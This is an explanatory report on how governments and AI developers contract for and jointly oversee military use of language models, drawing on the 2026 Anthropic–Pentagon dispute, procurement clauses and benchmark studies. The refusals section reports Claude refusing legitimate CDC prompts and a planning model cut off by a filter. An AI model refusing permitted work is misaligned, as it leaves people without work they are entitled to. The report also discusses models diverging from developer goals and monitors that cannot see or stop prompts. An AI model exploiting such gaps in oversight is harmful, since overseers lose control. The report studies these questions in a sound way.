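# Contracts and joint oversight in government and military use of AI systems

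## What do governments and AI developers have to agree on before a military uses a model?

Governments buy artificial intelligence for military and intelligence work from the same companies that sell it to the public. In the United States these are mainly Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini) and xAI (Grok). Before a military uses a model, the government and the developer have to agree on what it may do, what safety conditions it must meet, who reviews it once it is in use and what happens if they disagree. They can write the answers into a contract or set up a continuing arrangement for working them out together. Most of the public evidence is American, because a 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense brought emails, contract terms and technical facts into court. The department is also known as the Pentagon, and the current administration calls it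 the Department of War.

The products in question are general-purpose large language models. Developers train them on massive amounts of data to recognize patterns in language and produce text that resembles a person's. The same model can summarize a supply report, write computer code or suggest targets. With access to other software, it can also act as an agent, carrying out tasks without step-by-step direction. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, records as undisputed that these models can give answers that diverge from their developers' goals, and that the risk grows when a model acts with little human supervision. So a buyer who lists only the functions it wants, as it might for a payroll system, leaves most of the model's possible behaviour unaddressed.

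### From the developer to the user

A model usually passes through several hands on its way to an analyst or officer, and the terms can differ at each step.

The developer trains the model and sometimes makes a special version, such as Anthropic's Claude Gov models for national security users. A developer may sign directly with the government. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement to build prototypes, worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI signed agreements of the same size that month, according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026), which draws on contract documents that the news site The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit.

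A cloud provider then hosts the model on servers that meet the government's security rules. The provider typically has one agreement with the developer for the right to offer the model, and another with the agency that pays for the computing. The Department has used Claude Gov through partner companies' platforms since March 2025. The district court noted that those partners had agreed to Anthropic's usage policy, which lists what customers may and may not do.

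A contractor called an integrator often builds another company's model into its own system. Palantir is the main example. Its Maven Smart System put Claude on classified military networks, while Anthropic held its own prototype agreement with the Pentagon. The integrator signs a contract with the government and a separate commercial agreement with the developer. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) points out that the commercial agreement may be the one that governs use in the field, with different rights and remedies from those the developer negotiated directly with the government. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, cited such an agreement when he complained that Anthropic had questioned one military use of Claude. He wrote that Anthropic's terms with a prime contractor clearly permitted that use. Palantir is also the primary route by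 which Anthropic's models reach the British Ministry of Defence, according to Rosen in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*.

The agency then gives its staff access. These end users normally sign nothing with the developer and work under their employer's rules. What they can do depends heavily on how the model reached them. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that suppliers, deployment methods and security levels differ between the Pentagon's classified systems and GenAI.mil, its portal for unclassified work. One official complained to Vincent that GenAI.mil offered no way to build agents or connect a model to an email inbox. Someone summarising documents on GenAI.mil and someone using Maven may therefore be using the same developer's models under quite different terms.

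### Four matters to settle

The parties must first agree on the model's intended uses, which they can define broadly or narrowly. The July 2025 agreements covered prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", which excludes very little. A developer may add red lines, meaning uses it refuses to permit whatever the customer offers. The government may instead ask for a clause allowing "any lawful use", so that the law is the only limit. The 2026 dispute began when Anthropic refused to give up two red lines, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

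Safety conditions set out the tests a model must pass and the safeguards that must be in place before anyone relies on it. The district court found that cloud providers and the Department run security tests and their own evaluations on each new Claude model before approving it for operations. They give the model prompts that imitate real work and compare its behaviour with baselines and with human responses. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises this testing. Security testing can take months, as it did for OpenAI's product for unclassified military work, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026).

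A model that passes its tests can still fail in use, or gradually be put to uses nobody discussed. The parties therefore need to agree on how to review the model while it is in service, including who keeps records of prompts and answers, who may read them, and who must be told about failures. This is awkward on classified networks, where the people who understand the model best may not be allowed to see what it is working on. The same questions come up again with each new version, because Anthropic cannot patch a Claude model the way a software company patches a program. It has to train a replacement, which then needs its own evaluation.

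How the parties handle disagreements depends largely on the type of contract. Under the standard federal procurement rules, Tillipman explains, a contractor who objects to something the government does must typically keep performing and seek relief afterwards, usually in money. Anthropic's July 2025 award is an other transaction agreement, a flexible type of contract outside those rules. Under such an agreement, the parties have only the dispute procedures, termination rights and remedies they negotiated.

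### Contracts and joint oversight

A contractual mechanism is a limit or duty written into an agreement, with remedies if one side breaks it. A collaborative mechanism, or joint oversight, is a continuing arrangement in which the developer and customer share information, test together or settle hard cases by consultation. The main difference is that the parties to a contract settle questions about the model's use before deployment, whereas under joint oversight they agree on who will settle them later and with what information.

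Suppose an agency wants a model to summarise foreign intelligence reports for its analysts. The terms below are invented, but parties could adopt similar ones.

| Matter | Contractual mechanism | Joint oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Intended uses | A clause permits summaries of foreign reports and forbids compiling files on the country's own citizens. | Staff from both sides discuss each proposed new use before it starts. |
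| Safety conditions | The model must reach a stated accuracy on an agreed set of test reports. | Both sides test the model on realistic reports, compare failures and adjust the safeguards. |
| Review in service | The agency keeps logs and delivers an audit every quarter. | Developer's engineers with security clearances go through mistakes with the analysts every week. |
| Disagreement | The injured party gives notice, allows time for a remedy, then suspends or ends the service. | The working group refers the case to senior people on both sides. |

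If the model tends to drop the word "unconfirmed" when it shortens a report, its summaries might still meet the contract's accuracy figure, in which case the agency could not claim a breach. Engineers sitting with the analysts would have a fair chance of noticing the problem within days. But if the agency kept using the model despite the fault because it wanted the summaries quickly, consultation alone would not let the developer stop it, while a clause allowing suspension would, at least on paper.

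Real arrangements mix contracts and joint oversight, often in one document. Biddle reported that all four of the July 2025 agreements contain an "information sharing" provision, under which the company and the Pentagon give each other data. The agreements also scheduled "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which the companies would predict dangers from their own future models, according to the AI Now Institute's extract from *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. Because these duties to cooperate are contractual, the Pentagon could presumably require a company to attend such an exercise, but it would struggle to prove that the company had not been candid.

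OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes an arrangement reached in February 2026 that combines contract terms with cloud-only deployment, which keeps the model on servers and off weapons and other devices. OpenAI runs the technical safeguards around the model and provides security-cleared engineers and safety researchers. It also expects to join a working group that the Department plans to convene with developers and cloud providers.

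### Three kinds of limit

People arguing about military AI often conflate a written usage policy, behaviour trained into a model, and control over a deployed model, though a developer may have any one of these without the others. Suppose an analyst asks the summarising model to assemble a profile of a fellow citizen. A usage policy may forbid the request, but the model can still answer it. Training may lead the model to refuse even if the policy permits the request. Control after deployment depends on whether the developer can see the request, block it or switch the model off.

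Claude Gov shows how far a developer's contractual limits can exceed its technical control. Its usage policy for the Department always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but the district court described the policy as a purely contractual limit that Anthropic could not enforce by technical means. Anthropic cannot see the Department's prompts, and it cannot change a model or shut it down after deployment. A monitoring program scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the program cannot intervene. OpenAI describes having more control. It says it continues to run and update classifiers, which are separate programs that label prompts or outputs so that the company can flag or block some of them.

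Governments and developers also negotiate over how a model is trained to behave. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a contract document the Pentagon released called for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says it rejected that language in a draft, and the Pentagon says the phrase appears in no active contract with the company. Whichever document was final, someone at the Pentagon evidently saw that permission for a use would have little value if the model refused to help. In his January 2026 strategy memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth required "any lawful use" terms and also told the Department to use models "free from usage policy constraints". Tillipman reads the second phrase as covering technical safeguards and refusals as well as contract language.

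The distinction also matters in the court cases. Michael warned in his memorandum justifying the action against Anthropic that the company might disable or change Claude during an operation, which is a claim about control after deployment. The government later backed away from that claim, and its lawyers then argued that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance". Anthropic's lack of access to deployed models does not address this second concern, which is about training, but good enough testing before approval might.

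### Timeline

Most of the dates up to March 2026 come from the district court's order. Dates for the case in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court hearing Anthropic's other case, come mainly from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

- 2024: The Department of Defense begins using Claude in connection with military operations, according to the court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).
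- March 2025: The Department starts using Claude Gov through partner platforms.
- July 2025: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI sign prototype agreements worth up to $200 million each.
- Autumn 2025: The Department asks Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" as a condition of joining GenAI.mil.
- 9 January 2026: Hegseth orders "any lawful use" terms into the Department's AI contracts.
- 24 February 2026: Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to agree.
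- 27 February 2026: President Trump orders agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, Hegseth announces a supply chain risk designation, and OpenAI signs its agreement for classified networks.
- 2 March 2026: OpenAI publishes additional contract language on domestic surveillance.
- 3 March 2026: Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk, a finding that excludes it from certain government systems, under two separate statutes.
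- 9 March 2026: Anthropic sues in the California district court and the D.C. Circuit.
- 26 March 2026: The district court temporarily blocks the government's measures.
- 8 April 2026: The D.C. Circuit declines to suspend the designation before it.
- 1 May 2026: The Pentagon announces agreements with seven companies for classified networks, as recorded in MLex's *US DoD announces agreements with frontier AI companies for classified work* (2026).
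- 27 August 2026: The district court rules for Anthropic on most of its claims.
- 31 August 2026: The Pentagon announces that ChatGPT and Grok have joined Gemini on GenAI.mil, as reported by Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*.
- 10 September 2026: Michael tells reporters, including Vincent, that about 90% of the move away from Anthropic on classified systems is complete.
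- 25 September 2026: The D.C. Circuit upholds the exclusion under the other statute, the ruling covered in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).
- 13 October 2026: Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case.
- December 2026: The latest reported position is that of 20 November, with the rehearing request pending; Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely.

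## Why is it hard to specify and test a model's performance in advance?

A contract can hold a developer to a standard of performance only if the parties can describe the work and measure how well the model does it. Both are harder for a general-purpose language model than for most software. *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a UK Ministry of Defence directive on British military AI, explains why. With conventional software, engineers divide each requirement into smaller ones until they can match every piece of code to one of them. They often can't do this with machine learning, because the model's behaviour comes from training data and not from code written for each requirement. Testers can then only try the model on examples, and the results are useful only if the examples resemble the real work.

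It is hard to know which test examples are close enough to real use, because models do well on some tasks and fail on others that look similar or easier, and users cannot readily predict which. It is therefore worth checking that a model meant to analyse satellite photographs can count to ten, which an employer would take for granted in a human analyst.

### Easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem with questions that most people can answer. The Google researchers collected elementary AI mistakes that users had posted online, identified the skill behind each one, and wrote new questions to test those skills. They kept a question only if at least one of five models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI got it wrong at least once in four tries. In one question, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a photograph that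 have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The test has 544 questions, in groups of four closely related ones.

The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When the researchers gave credit only for consistent success, across repeated tries and across the related questions in a family, the same five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Some other models did far worse. One had a gap of 80 percentage points between what it could get right at least once and what it got right consistently.

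Simple arithmetic explains part of the drop. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes fall at random, it will get four questions in a row right only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). A supplier could truthfully advertise 97% accuracy for a model that a customer finds unreliable on about one family of tasks in seven. A contract that requires "accuracy" without specifying how many attempts count, and whether small changes in wording should matter, allows both descriptions. The percentages probably overstate how often models fail on everyday easy questions, since Kelly and colleagues selected questions that a model had already answered incorrectly.

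Visual perception accounted for 73% of the remaining wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, found that models were even weaker at counting. Their accuracy ranged from 4.6% to 27.5%, even as their overall scores rose. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was stronger overall than Qwen-3.8-Max but worse at perceiving colour. An agency that chose a model for counting vehicles in aerial photographs by its overall score could easily pick the wrong one.

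### Military planning

Models are similarly uneven on tasks closer to military staff work. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on mission analysis, the stage at which a staff reads its orders, intelligence and legal guidance and defines the problem before anyone proposes a plan. Experts invented ten crises and wrote ten to twelve documents for each, with deliberate gaps and contradictions. They also wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for a good brief. Each model read the documents and wrote briefs of up to 3,000 words, which another model graded against the requirements.

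The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, met 62% of the requirements. Overall, the models met 58% of requirements when a single document stated the answer, 49% when they had to combine several facts, and 33% when they had to infer something that no document stated. They were especially poor at identifying what a commander would need to know before making a decision. Letting them reason more made no consistent difference.

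Six in ten failures were omissions. In one case, the documents included a table of seven partner governments. Claude Opus 5 cited the table three times in its brief but referred only to "willing regional partners". A planner would need the names, but a reviewer checking for false statements would pass the phrase because it is accurate. The models also made outright mistakes, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. Every brief contained three to five mistakes that the experts had listed in advance as harmful.

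GPT-6 Astra made the fewest harmful mistakes but ranked fifth for covering what the brief should contain. Anyone writing a performance standard would have to decide which matters more. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues awarded 9 points for meeting a critical requirement and 2 for meeting a slightly important one, and deducted 5 or 9 for a harmful mistake. A buyer could reasonably choose different weights and get a different ranking.

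Experts also sometimes disagree about whether a brief has met a requirement. Four trained military planners graded the same 190 items and split evenly on 26 of them. A contract that required "an adequate mission analysis" would be open to the same disagreements. The study also included no briefs written by people, so its 62% figure cannot show whether the best model is worse than a staff officer with the same documents and word limit. The study is better evidence of where models are weak than of whether a military should use them.

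*WARBENCH* (2026) tested nine models on 136 tactical scenarios from wars since 1945. The reasoning of open-source models deteriorated severely when the terrain was complex or one side was much stronger than the other. A test with mostly open ground and evenly matched forces would therefore overstate how well these models perform, even if every scenario were realistic.

### How a model can pass and still fail

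The same problem can arise in an acceptance test, which a product must pass before the customer takes delivery. For example, a contract might require a model to classify intelligence reports with 95% accuracy. The agency tests the model on 900 reports of common types and 100 of rare types. The model classifies 98% of the common reports and 70% of the rare ones correctly, so it passes with an overall accuracy of 95.2%. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic would apply to any model with a similar weakness.

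| | Acceptance test | Later use |
|---|---|---|
| Common reports | 882 right out of 900 | 490 right out of 500 |
| Rare reports | 70 right out of 100 | 350 right out of 500 |
| Total | 952 right out of 1,000 | 840 right out of 1,000 |
| Accuracy | 95.2% | 84% |

The model passes the test, but then a crisis breaks out in a region the agency had hardly followed, and half of the incoming reports are of the rare types. Accuracy falls to 84% and mistakes more than triple, from 48 to 160 per thousand reports, even though nobody has altered the model. The developer delivered what the contract required, so the agency would have trouble claiming a breach.

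If *r* is the share of rare reports, overall accuracy is 0.98 − 0.28*r*, which drops below 95% when rare reports exceed about 10.7% of the total. The test used 10%, so the model barely passed, but the agency could not tell from the 95.2% score alone that a slightly larger share of rare reports would have made it fail. Chance could also change the result. If the agency drew a fresh 1,000 reports in the same proportions, a model with these true accuracy rates would fail about one time in three.

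The contract could set a separate minimum for each type of report. A minimum of 90% on the rare ones would have excluded this model. But the parties can set a minimum only for categories they have thought of, and they need enough examples of each to measure accuracy. With 100 rare reports, a score of 70% is consistent with a true accuracy of anywhere from about 60% to 78%. For a kind of conflict that has not happened yet, there may be no real examples. Economists call an agreement that leaves some circumstances unaddressed an incomplete contract, and contracts for general-purpose models will probably always be incomplete.

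Accuracy on a set of reports also doesn't measure how well people use the answers. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, cites the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 civilians. Investigators concluded that the ship's Aegis combat system had performed as designed and that its operators misread ambiguous signals under stress. Kreps worries that rapid deployment of AI will leave operators less time to rehearse difficult conditions. People can also trust a system too little. *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, an undated policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that expert test pilots in a US programme to develop autonomous air-combat software often overrode the software too early because its tactics were unfamiliar. The memo recommends testing people and models together,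 which seems right whenever a person is supposed to catch the model's mistakes.

### Refusals

A model can fail its user by refusing a legitimate request, even if it says nothing false. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explained that the agency was using Anthropic's general commercial model instead of Claude Gov. Once Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work.

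The government's lawyers repeatedly cited the episode in their case against Anthropic. The court found nothing in the record to suggest that the CDC thought the restrictions were malicious or even negligent, or that it was unhappy with how Anthropic resolved them. A more plausible explanation is that the agency was using a commercial model whose developer had set its refusals with the general public in mind. A disease agency may have good reason to ask questions that the developer would not want to answer for an anonymous stranger. If someone had first tested the agency's typical prompts on the exact version it was going to use, they would probably have found the problem before its staff did.

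Refusals can cluster in particular subjects, so an average score can hide them. In the planning study, a content filter cut Claude Fable 5.1 off in mid-sentence, with no refusal message, in every brief it wrote about one crisis and in four of five about another. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues graded the incomplete briefs as written, reasonably treating a planning system's failure to handle two crises in ten as part of its performance. Without the nine truncated briefs, the model scored about as well as Claude Opus 5. An agency that had tested it only on the other eight crises would not have discovered the problem.

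Contracts therefore need to specify how refusals count. Suppose a model refuses 4% of legitimate requests and gets 98% of the rest right. Its accuracy is 98% if refusals are excluded but only 94% if they count as failures, so whether it meets a 95% requirement depends on the definition. The parties also have to list requests that the model should refuse, and tests designed for civilians are a poor guide to these. A model could do well on a civilian safety test by refusing anything to do with weapons, but it would be nearly useless to an army, and its score would reveal little about whether it could tell a lawful order from an unlawful one. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) built a test from the legal and ethical standards that govern US military operations and found that 21 models varied substantially in how well they followed them.

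### From acceptance to replacement

Some of the American government's checks on a new model cover only security. In June 2025, the Pentagon and the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's buying, cleared Claude at the highest cloud-security levels for unclassified and controlled unclassified information. An agency can conclude from this clearance that it can safely put its data into the system, but not that the model's answers will be good.

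The evaluations that cloud providers and the Pentagon run on each new Claude model are meant to find that out. They include a comparison with human responses, which the planning study lacks. Anthropic only responds to the Pentagon's feedback and requests. This gives the government an independent result, but Anthropic's staff, who know the model's behavior best, have little say in what evaluators try unless the two sides agree to test together.

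In his memorandum against Anthropic, Emil Michael warned of "drift", the possibility that Claude could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data. The district court found it undisputed that a deployed Claude model is static and cannot degrade or change by itself. It also noted that the government's record contained no explanation of why testing before deployment would fail to catch drift or hidden biases. These points undercut the memorandum, but they do not prove that testing would catch everything, because a test can reveal a bias only if some of the prompts bring it out.

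Engineers also use "drift" for a decline that happens when the work changes but the model doesn't, as when the rare reports become common. The agency can detect this only by monitoring the model in use. It could ask people to check a sample of answers. At 84% accuracy, they would find about 16 mistakes in every 100 answers, compared with about 5 before. The agency could also count the rare reports coming in, which takes less work because nobody has to determine the correct answers. With Claude Gov, the agency or its integrator would have to do this monitoring, since Anthropic cannot see the prompts.

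Monitoring requires good records. Kreps wants agencies to record the time, model version, confidence threshold and supporting evidence for every AI-assisted recommendation, so that investigators can later reconstruct a decision. Without the model version, investigators could not tell whether a run of mistakes began before or after the agency changed models.

A higher score on the old test is not enough reason for an agency to replace its Claude model with a new one. Suppose the new model gets every common report right but only 60% of the rare ones. It would score 96% on the acceptance test, compared with the old model's 95.2%. But if half the reports were of the rare types, it would score 80%, compared with the old model's 84%. The evaluators should therefore compare the two models on each type of report and on the mix of reports the agency now receives.

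If a new model performs poorly, the agency may want to roll back to the previous version. It can do so only if somebody has kept that version running, approved and compatible with the surrounding software. The contract should specify who does this and for how long, because a developer or cloud provider may have little reason to keep paying for an old model. Rolling back will not help if the problem is that the mission changed, since the old model would receive the same unfamiliar reports.

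### What the Pentagon's guidance requires

Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined whether official guidance would lead a Pentagon office to plan for all this. They studied the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Department's main process for buying software, and the related instructions on testing, security, data and responsible AI. Too few records are accessible to compare real programmes, so they imagined one for an AI system that combines images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator, and another for conventional software that plans fuel-efficient flights.

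They worked through the planning documents that the pathway requires for both programs and looked for guidance on five matters: data, testing, cybersecurity and traceability, management after deployment, and human oversight. They rated the guidance on each as explicit, partial or absent. Explicit guidance gave a direct instruction, assigned a role, set a trigger for a decision or specified what a document must contain. The flight planner served as a control. If the guidance was adequate for it but inadequate for the targeting system, the problem probably came from the AI.

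For the targeting system, existing guidance was rated explicit only on testing, and that rating relied partly on supplementary guidance from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The other four matters were only partly covered. The core instructions contain little on how to set a pass mark for a system whose behaviour varies with conditions, so an office that overlooked the supplement might test a targeting model much as it would test a flight planner. For the flight planner, the existing guidance was generally sufficient.

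The gap after deployment is most relevant to the acceptance-test example. Lugo and Davis found no clear criteria in the guidance for deciding when performance has drifted, when a model needs retraining or when the system needs new approval. They warn that offices may approve a major change of model as if it were a routine software update. The guidance also does not require a record linking each release to its data, model and settings. Without such a record, an office could struggle to explain a failure or return to a version that worked.

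M-25-22, a government-wide memorandum on buying AI, provides some of what is missing. It supports contract terms for continued testing and monitoring, recommends test data that the agency controls and that resemble conditions in use, and covers rollback and the standards a new version must meet before deployment. But it sets no threshold for how far performance can decline before the agency should act. Lugo and Davis recommend that each programme's support plan define its own triggers for monitoring, retraining, rollback and renewed approval. Their proposal is sensible, and an office could adopt it without waiting for the Pentagon to rewrite the pathway.

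One of the study's two authors, who had worked in defence acquisition, did all the rating, so nobody knows whether another expert would have agreed. The study covers planning on paper, not what offices do in practice. Lugo and Davis also caution that their findings may apply less to simpler office tools such as GenAI.mil, while for weapons the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 adds further requirements. Still, the Federation of American Scientists memo took a different approach and reached a compatible view. According to the memo, the Pentagon had no standardised, enforceable safety benchmarks for AI, despite a pilot project with Scale AI, the company where most of the planning study's authors work. The memo also noted that there is no consensus on how often to re-test a system in use.

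### Britain's rules

The British directive, known as JSP 936, is more specific about the conditions a test should cover. It says a system's requirements must describe the operating context, including how common different kinds of data are in training and testing. In the acceptance-test example, the nine-to-one mix of reports would have had to be written down, and someone might then have questioned it. According to the directive, rare categories may need extra weight in the data so that a system handles them properly when they occur. It also advises testers to include cases at and beyond the limits of the conditions the system was designed for.

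Developers must use separate data to train a model, check its progress and verify the result, and a separate team must be responsible for verification. Plans should cover how the organisation will monitor performance throughout the system's life. Users must take part in testing, including after a software update or retraining. When Britain uses AI developed abroad, a Responsible AI Senior Officer in the organisation concerned must be satisfied that it meets British policy. According to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*, every major organisation in the Ministry of Defence has now appointed one.

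Several of these rules are hard to apply to a model such as Claude. The ministry has no say in how Anthropic divides its training data and is unlikely to see much of it. It can control the data it uses for its own verification, so in practice it has to rely mostly on that test. A foreign developer can promise good practice in the earlier stages, but the officer who signs off will have to take much of that on trust.

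The UK Ministry of Defence calls the directive an "aiming point or ideal end state". It tells teams that cannot yet comply to understand the risk and plan how they will get there. The published version, 1.1, dates from November 2024 and is meant to be reviewed at least every two years, so a review is now due. That is slow for AI. A British government letter, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), states that AI models' capabilities are doubling every four months, which would mean six doublings between reviews. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, says that recent reforms have made British defence procurement faster without necessarily making it suit AI.

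### When the mission changes but the model does not

The hardest case for a contract is when an agency changes how it uses a model that the developer has not changed. For example, an agency might approve a model for one region and then start using it for another. Because there is no new version, the change doesn't trigger another round of acceptance testing, and a developer that cannot see the prompts may never learn of it.

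The agency has to do the re-testing because it decided to change the mission, has the new reports, and employs the people who can judge the answers. In the United States, the office that runs the programme does this, and the official responsible for approving it decides whether the approval still holds. An integrator may carry out the work if its contract provides for it. But the pathway sets no clear trigger for a re-test, so it may depend on somebody noticing that it is needed. In Britain, the duty follows more directly from the written rules. The requirements include the operating context, so a new context means new requirements, and the ministry's own staff have to show that the system meets them.

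A contract can supply the missing trigger for re-testing. It might require the agency to re-test the model before using it for a new region, language or type of source, and whenever rare reports exceed 10% of a month's total. It should also specify who pays for the new tests and whether the agency may keep using the model in the meantime. The agency will badly want to do so during a crisis, when the old test results are least likely to apply.

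The developer can share what it knows about the model's weaknesses. JSP 936 requires developers to supply the information others need to understand the risks of using a model, and says this should include known errors. For a general-purpose model, a complete list would be very long, and picking out the relevant entries requires some knowledge of the new mission. If the mission is classified, the agency may be unable to share that knowledge with developer staff who lack a security clearance.

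## What do the written terms allow and forbid?

Even when a model works well, an agency can use it for something its developer opposes. Since 2025, the US government and its suppliers have tried several ways of writing limits on such uses. Anthropic wanted to ban two uses outright. OpenAI and Google gave the Pentagon general permission for lawful uses and added narrower limits, most of which depend on existing law or on words such as "intentionally" and "appropriate".

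### Which texts are public

No full contract for a language model on the Pentagon's classified networks appears to be public. Anyone comparing the terms has to rely on extracts that companies chose to publish, court records and leaks.

The district court's order is the best source on Anthropic's terms. Anthropic's government usage policy banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare but was otherwise fairly permissive. By January 2026 it contained fewer restrictions than the company's commercial policy, and it allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. Anthropic agreed during the negotiations to drop most of the remaining restrictions.

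OpenAI published several paragraphs of its February agreement and added two sentences on 2 March. The Intercept's lawsuit also produced an amendment to OpenAI's contract dated 27 February. The government blacked out the amendment's entire section on "System Oversight", as Biddle reported, and its description of the special models that OpenAI is to test and refine. OpenAI did not supply the full contract when The Intercept asked about it.

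A Pentagon official confirmed that Google's agreement exists, and a Google spokesperson said the company had amended its contract, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The evidence for the agreement's wording is weaker because it comes from The Information, a technology news site, which relied on a person familiar with the matter, according to Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026). In September, The Intercept was still waiting for the government to release the classified-network contracts of OpenAI's competitors. The agreements that the Pentagon announced on 1 May also appear to be unpublished. Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) lists the other companies involved as SpaceX, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services.

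The General Services Administration (GSA) has been more open about its standard clause for AI contracts. It published a complete draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March and has revised it twice since.

| Text | General permission | Domestic surveillance | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon | Whatever the policy does not forbid | No mass surveillance of Americans | No lethal autonomous warfare |
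| OpenAI, February 2026 | "All lawful purposes" | No "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information | No independent direction of weapons where law or policy requires human control |
| OpenAI, March additions | Unchanged | No intentional surveillance of US persons, including with purchased data | Unchanged |
| Google, as reported | "Any lawful government purpose" | "Should not" be used for mass surveillance, perhaps with an exception for supervised use | "Should not" be used without appropriate human oversight |
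| GSA's March draft | "Any lawful Government purpose" | No specific limit | No specific limit |

### General permissions and lists of purposes

Hegseth's memo of 9 January gave the Department 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The order appears under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Tillipman quotes the memo's statement that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend.

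An "any lawful use" clause covers even uses that nobody had thought of when the parties signed. If the contract instead lists permitted purposes, the agency needs the developer's agreement for anything else. Under "any lawful use", the agency's lawyers decide whether a use is legal. With a list, the contracting officer, who signs and amends contracts for the government, makes the first decision about whether a task falls within it. The developer can dispute that decision by pointing to the contract, which is easier than arguing with the government about constitutional law.

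GSA first proposed the broad permission and then retreated from it. Its March draft licensed the government to use a contractor's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". Under that draft, the system also "must not refuse" a request because of the contractor's "discretionary policies", but the contractor would not have to retrain the model. An agency could presumably have made the contractor switch off a filter, but not remove a refusal the model had learned in training.

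Companies objected to the March draft. In June, GSA proposed to limit the licence to the purposes and scope of work set out in each contract or order, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

GSA announced the final version of the clause on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October, according to the law firm Covington's blog, *Inside Government Contracts*. GSA issued it as a class deviation, a policy that departs from the agency's own purchasing regulations. It will apply until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contracting officers can also add the clause to existing contracts. Will's detailed account of the final version mentions neither the broad licence nor the ban on refusals, which suggests but does not prove that GSA kept to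 its June retreat.

GSA's final AI contract clause takes precedence over any conflicting contractor policy or terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A developer selling to a civilian agency therefore cannot count on its standard usage policy and should write any limits it wants to keep into the contract's scope of work.

### Flat prohibitions

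Anthropic's two bans apply whether or not a use is legal. If the Department's lawyers concluded that some form of mass surveillance was lawful, the Department would still break its agreement by using Claude for it.

People still have to interpret a flat ban. "Mass" could refer to the number of people under surveillance, or to any search that does not start with a suspect. "Lethal autonomous warfare" leaves open how much a person has to do before a strike stops being autonomous. Tillipman notes a Washington Post report that Claude, running inside Palantir's Maven system, was generating proposed targets in the Iran campaign. That seems compatible with the ban if someone examines each target before approving it, but less so if the person approves hundreds of targets an hour without looking into them.

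Under ordinary contract law, neither party's reading of the policy binds the other, even though Anthropic wrote it and would expect its own reading to count. If the two cannot agree, a judge or another decision-maker they have chosen settles the dispute. Until then, the Department acts on its own reading because Anthropic cannot see the prompts.

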